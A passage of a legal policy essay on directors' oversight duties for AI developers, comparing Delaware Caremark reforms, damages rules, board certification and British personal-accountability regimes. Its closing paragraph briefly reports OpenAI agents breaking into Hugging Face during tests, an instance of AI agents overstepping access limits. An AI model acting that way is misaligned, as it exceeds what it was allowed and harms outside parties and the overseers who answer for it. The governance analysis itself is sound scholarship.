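Keeping quiet is also risky. At the start of a case, courts can draw inferences against directors from missing or redacted documents, and a board with no papers on a critical subject looks like Blue Bell's. In the Meta case, according to Scott+Scott, the court sanctioned former chief operating officer Sheryl Sandberg over destroyed emails. Zurn also made frank reporting safer in the 2026 *Boeing* opinion by refusing to treat detailed safety reports as proof of disloyalty. Directors are usually safest when they record both the warning and the board's response.

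On balance, the objection holds for particular warnings but not for reporting systems in general. The duty encourages boards to have regular safety papers, although it also gives managers a reason to make those papers vague. The best remedy is information that managers do not control, such as the quarterly whistleblower reports that SB 53 requires, because neither managers nor directors decide whether whistleblowers' concerns are written down.

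### Reforms that would give the duty more force

*Splitting Caremark's Atom* (Bubb and Cohen, 2026) proposes replacing Delaware's oversight duty with two duties. The first would require reasonable systems for monitoring business risks, including those that no law regulates. Courts would review the monitoring process for gross negligence, but a company's charter could excuse directors from damages. The second would require systems for obeying the law, even on matters that are not central to the business. Directors could be liable for grossly negligent inattention, and no charter could excuse it.

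For an AI developer, the second duty would be the more important change. Directors who spent ten minutes a year on SB 53 compliance could be liable even if they sincerely thought that was enough, and Alphabet could not defend itself by arguing that AI safety is a small part of its business. A board that neglected an unregulated danger would face closer review than it does now, but the company's charter would normally protect directors from paying damages. The proposal would also be only as strict as the statutes it relies on, and developers largely write their own obligations under SB 53.

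Shapira agrees with Bubb and Cohen that courts should change how they calculate damages. Suppose a developer skips a legally required test, earns an extra $3 billion by launching early, and later pays $2 billion in fines and compensation. Under the traditional rule, which subtracts the gains from the losses, its directors would owe nothing. Under the approach in both articles, courts would ignore the $3 billion. Shapira mentions legal scholar Cynthia Williams's suggestion that the damages could go into a fund for the injured, which would also stop shareholders from profiting twice.

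Delaware may hesitate to adopt any of this while it competes with Texas and Nevada for companies. In Bloomberg Law's report on the Blue Bell trial, a defence lawyer said that a board-friendly ruling could give Delaware's court an edge over those states. Legislators elsewhere can avoid that problem by attaching duties to training or selling models, since a developer cannot escape such rules by reincorporating.

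| Reform | What it would add | Could officials act before harm? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate duties in Delaware | Liability for gross negligence in legal compliance | No, shareholders would still enforce it | Depends on other laws, and companies can leave |
| A statutory duty on the board | A clear obligation to approve and oversee catastrophic-risk controls | Yes, if a regulator enforces it | Boards may approve documents without examining them |
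| Certification by directors | A signed statement each year that the controls exist and work | Yes, when the statement is false or missing | Signing can become routine |
| Personal accountability | Named managers answer to a regulator for particular risks | Yes | Requires an expert regulator |

The EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS2, is a precedent for a statutory board duty. It requires the boards of many important companies to approve and oversee measures against cyber risk, and to take training. A similar law for AI would settle whether directors have a "known duty to act", the weakest point in a Delaware claim about an unregulated danger. An American state that wanted to avoid a conflict with Delaware over directors' duties could require the developer to obtain its board's approval, just as SB 53 requires the company to send reports to directors.

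Certification would make it harder for a board to say that nobody had raised the subject. New York's Department of Financial Services, which will host the state's new AI office, already requires banks and insurers to certify each year that they comply with its cybersecurity rules or admit that they do not. The chief executive and the head of information security must both sign. A director of an AI developer would have more reason to ask for independent tests before signing a certification than before listening to a presentation. The certification would have to make a specific claim, such as that every test involving hacking had working monitoring, because directors could learn nothing and still sign a general assurance that the company manages catastrophic risk.

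British banking rules go furthest in holding individual managers responsible. Since 2016, regulators have approved banks' most senior managers in advance, and each manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in that manager's area, the regulator can fine or ban the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2023 a regulator fined the former chief information officer of TSB £81,620 over a computer migration that had locked customers out of their accounts. The officer had not intended harm, and a Delaware shareholder would have struggled to prove bad faith on similar facts.

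The British regulators have punished few people under these rules, so there is limited evidence that personal accountability prevents failures. Personal accountability could also make able engineers reluctant to take the most dangerous jobs, which was Allen's worry about directors. But the rules are useful even when nobody is punished, because they make a bank decide in advance who is responsible for what. OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face when the company promised clearer rules on who could stop a test. Under a similar regime, it would have had to name that person before the tests began.
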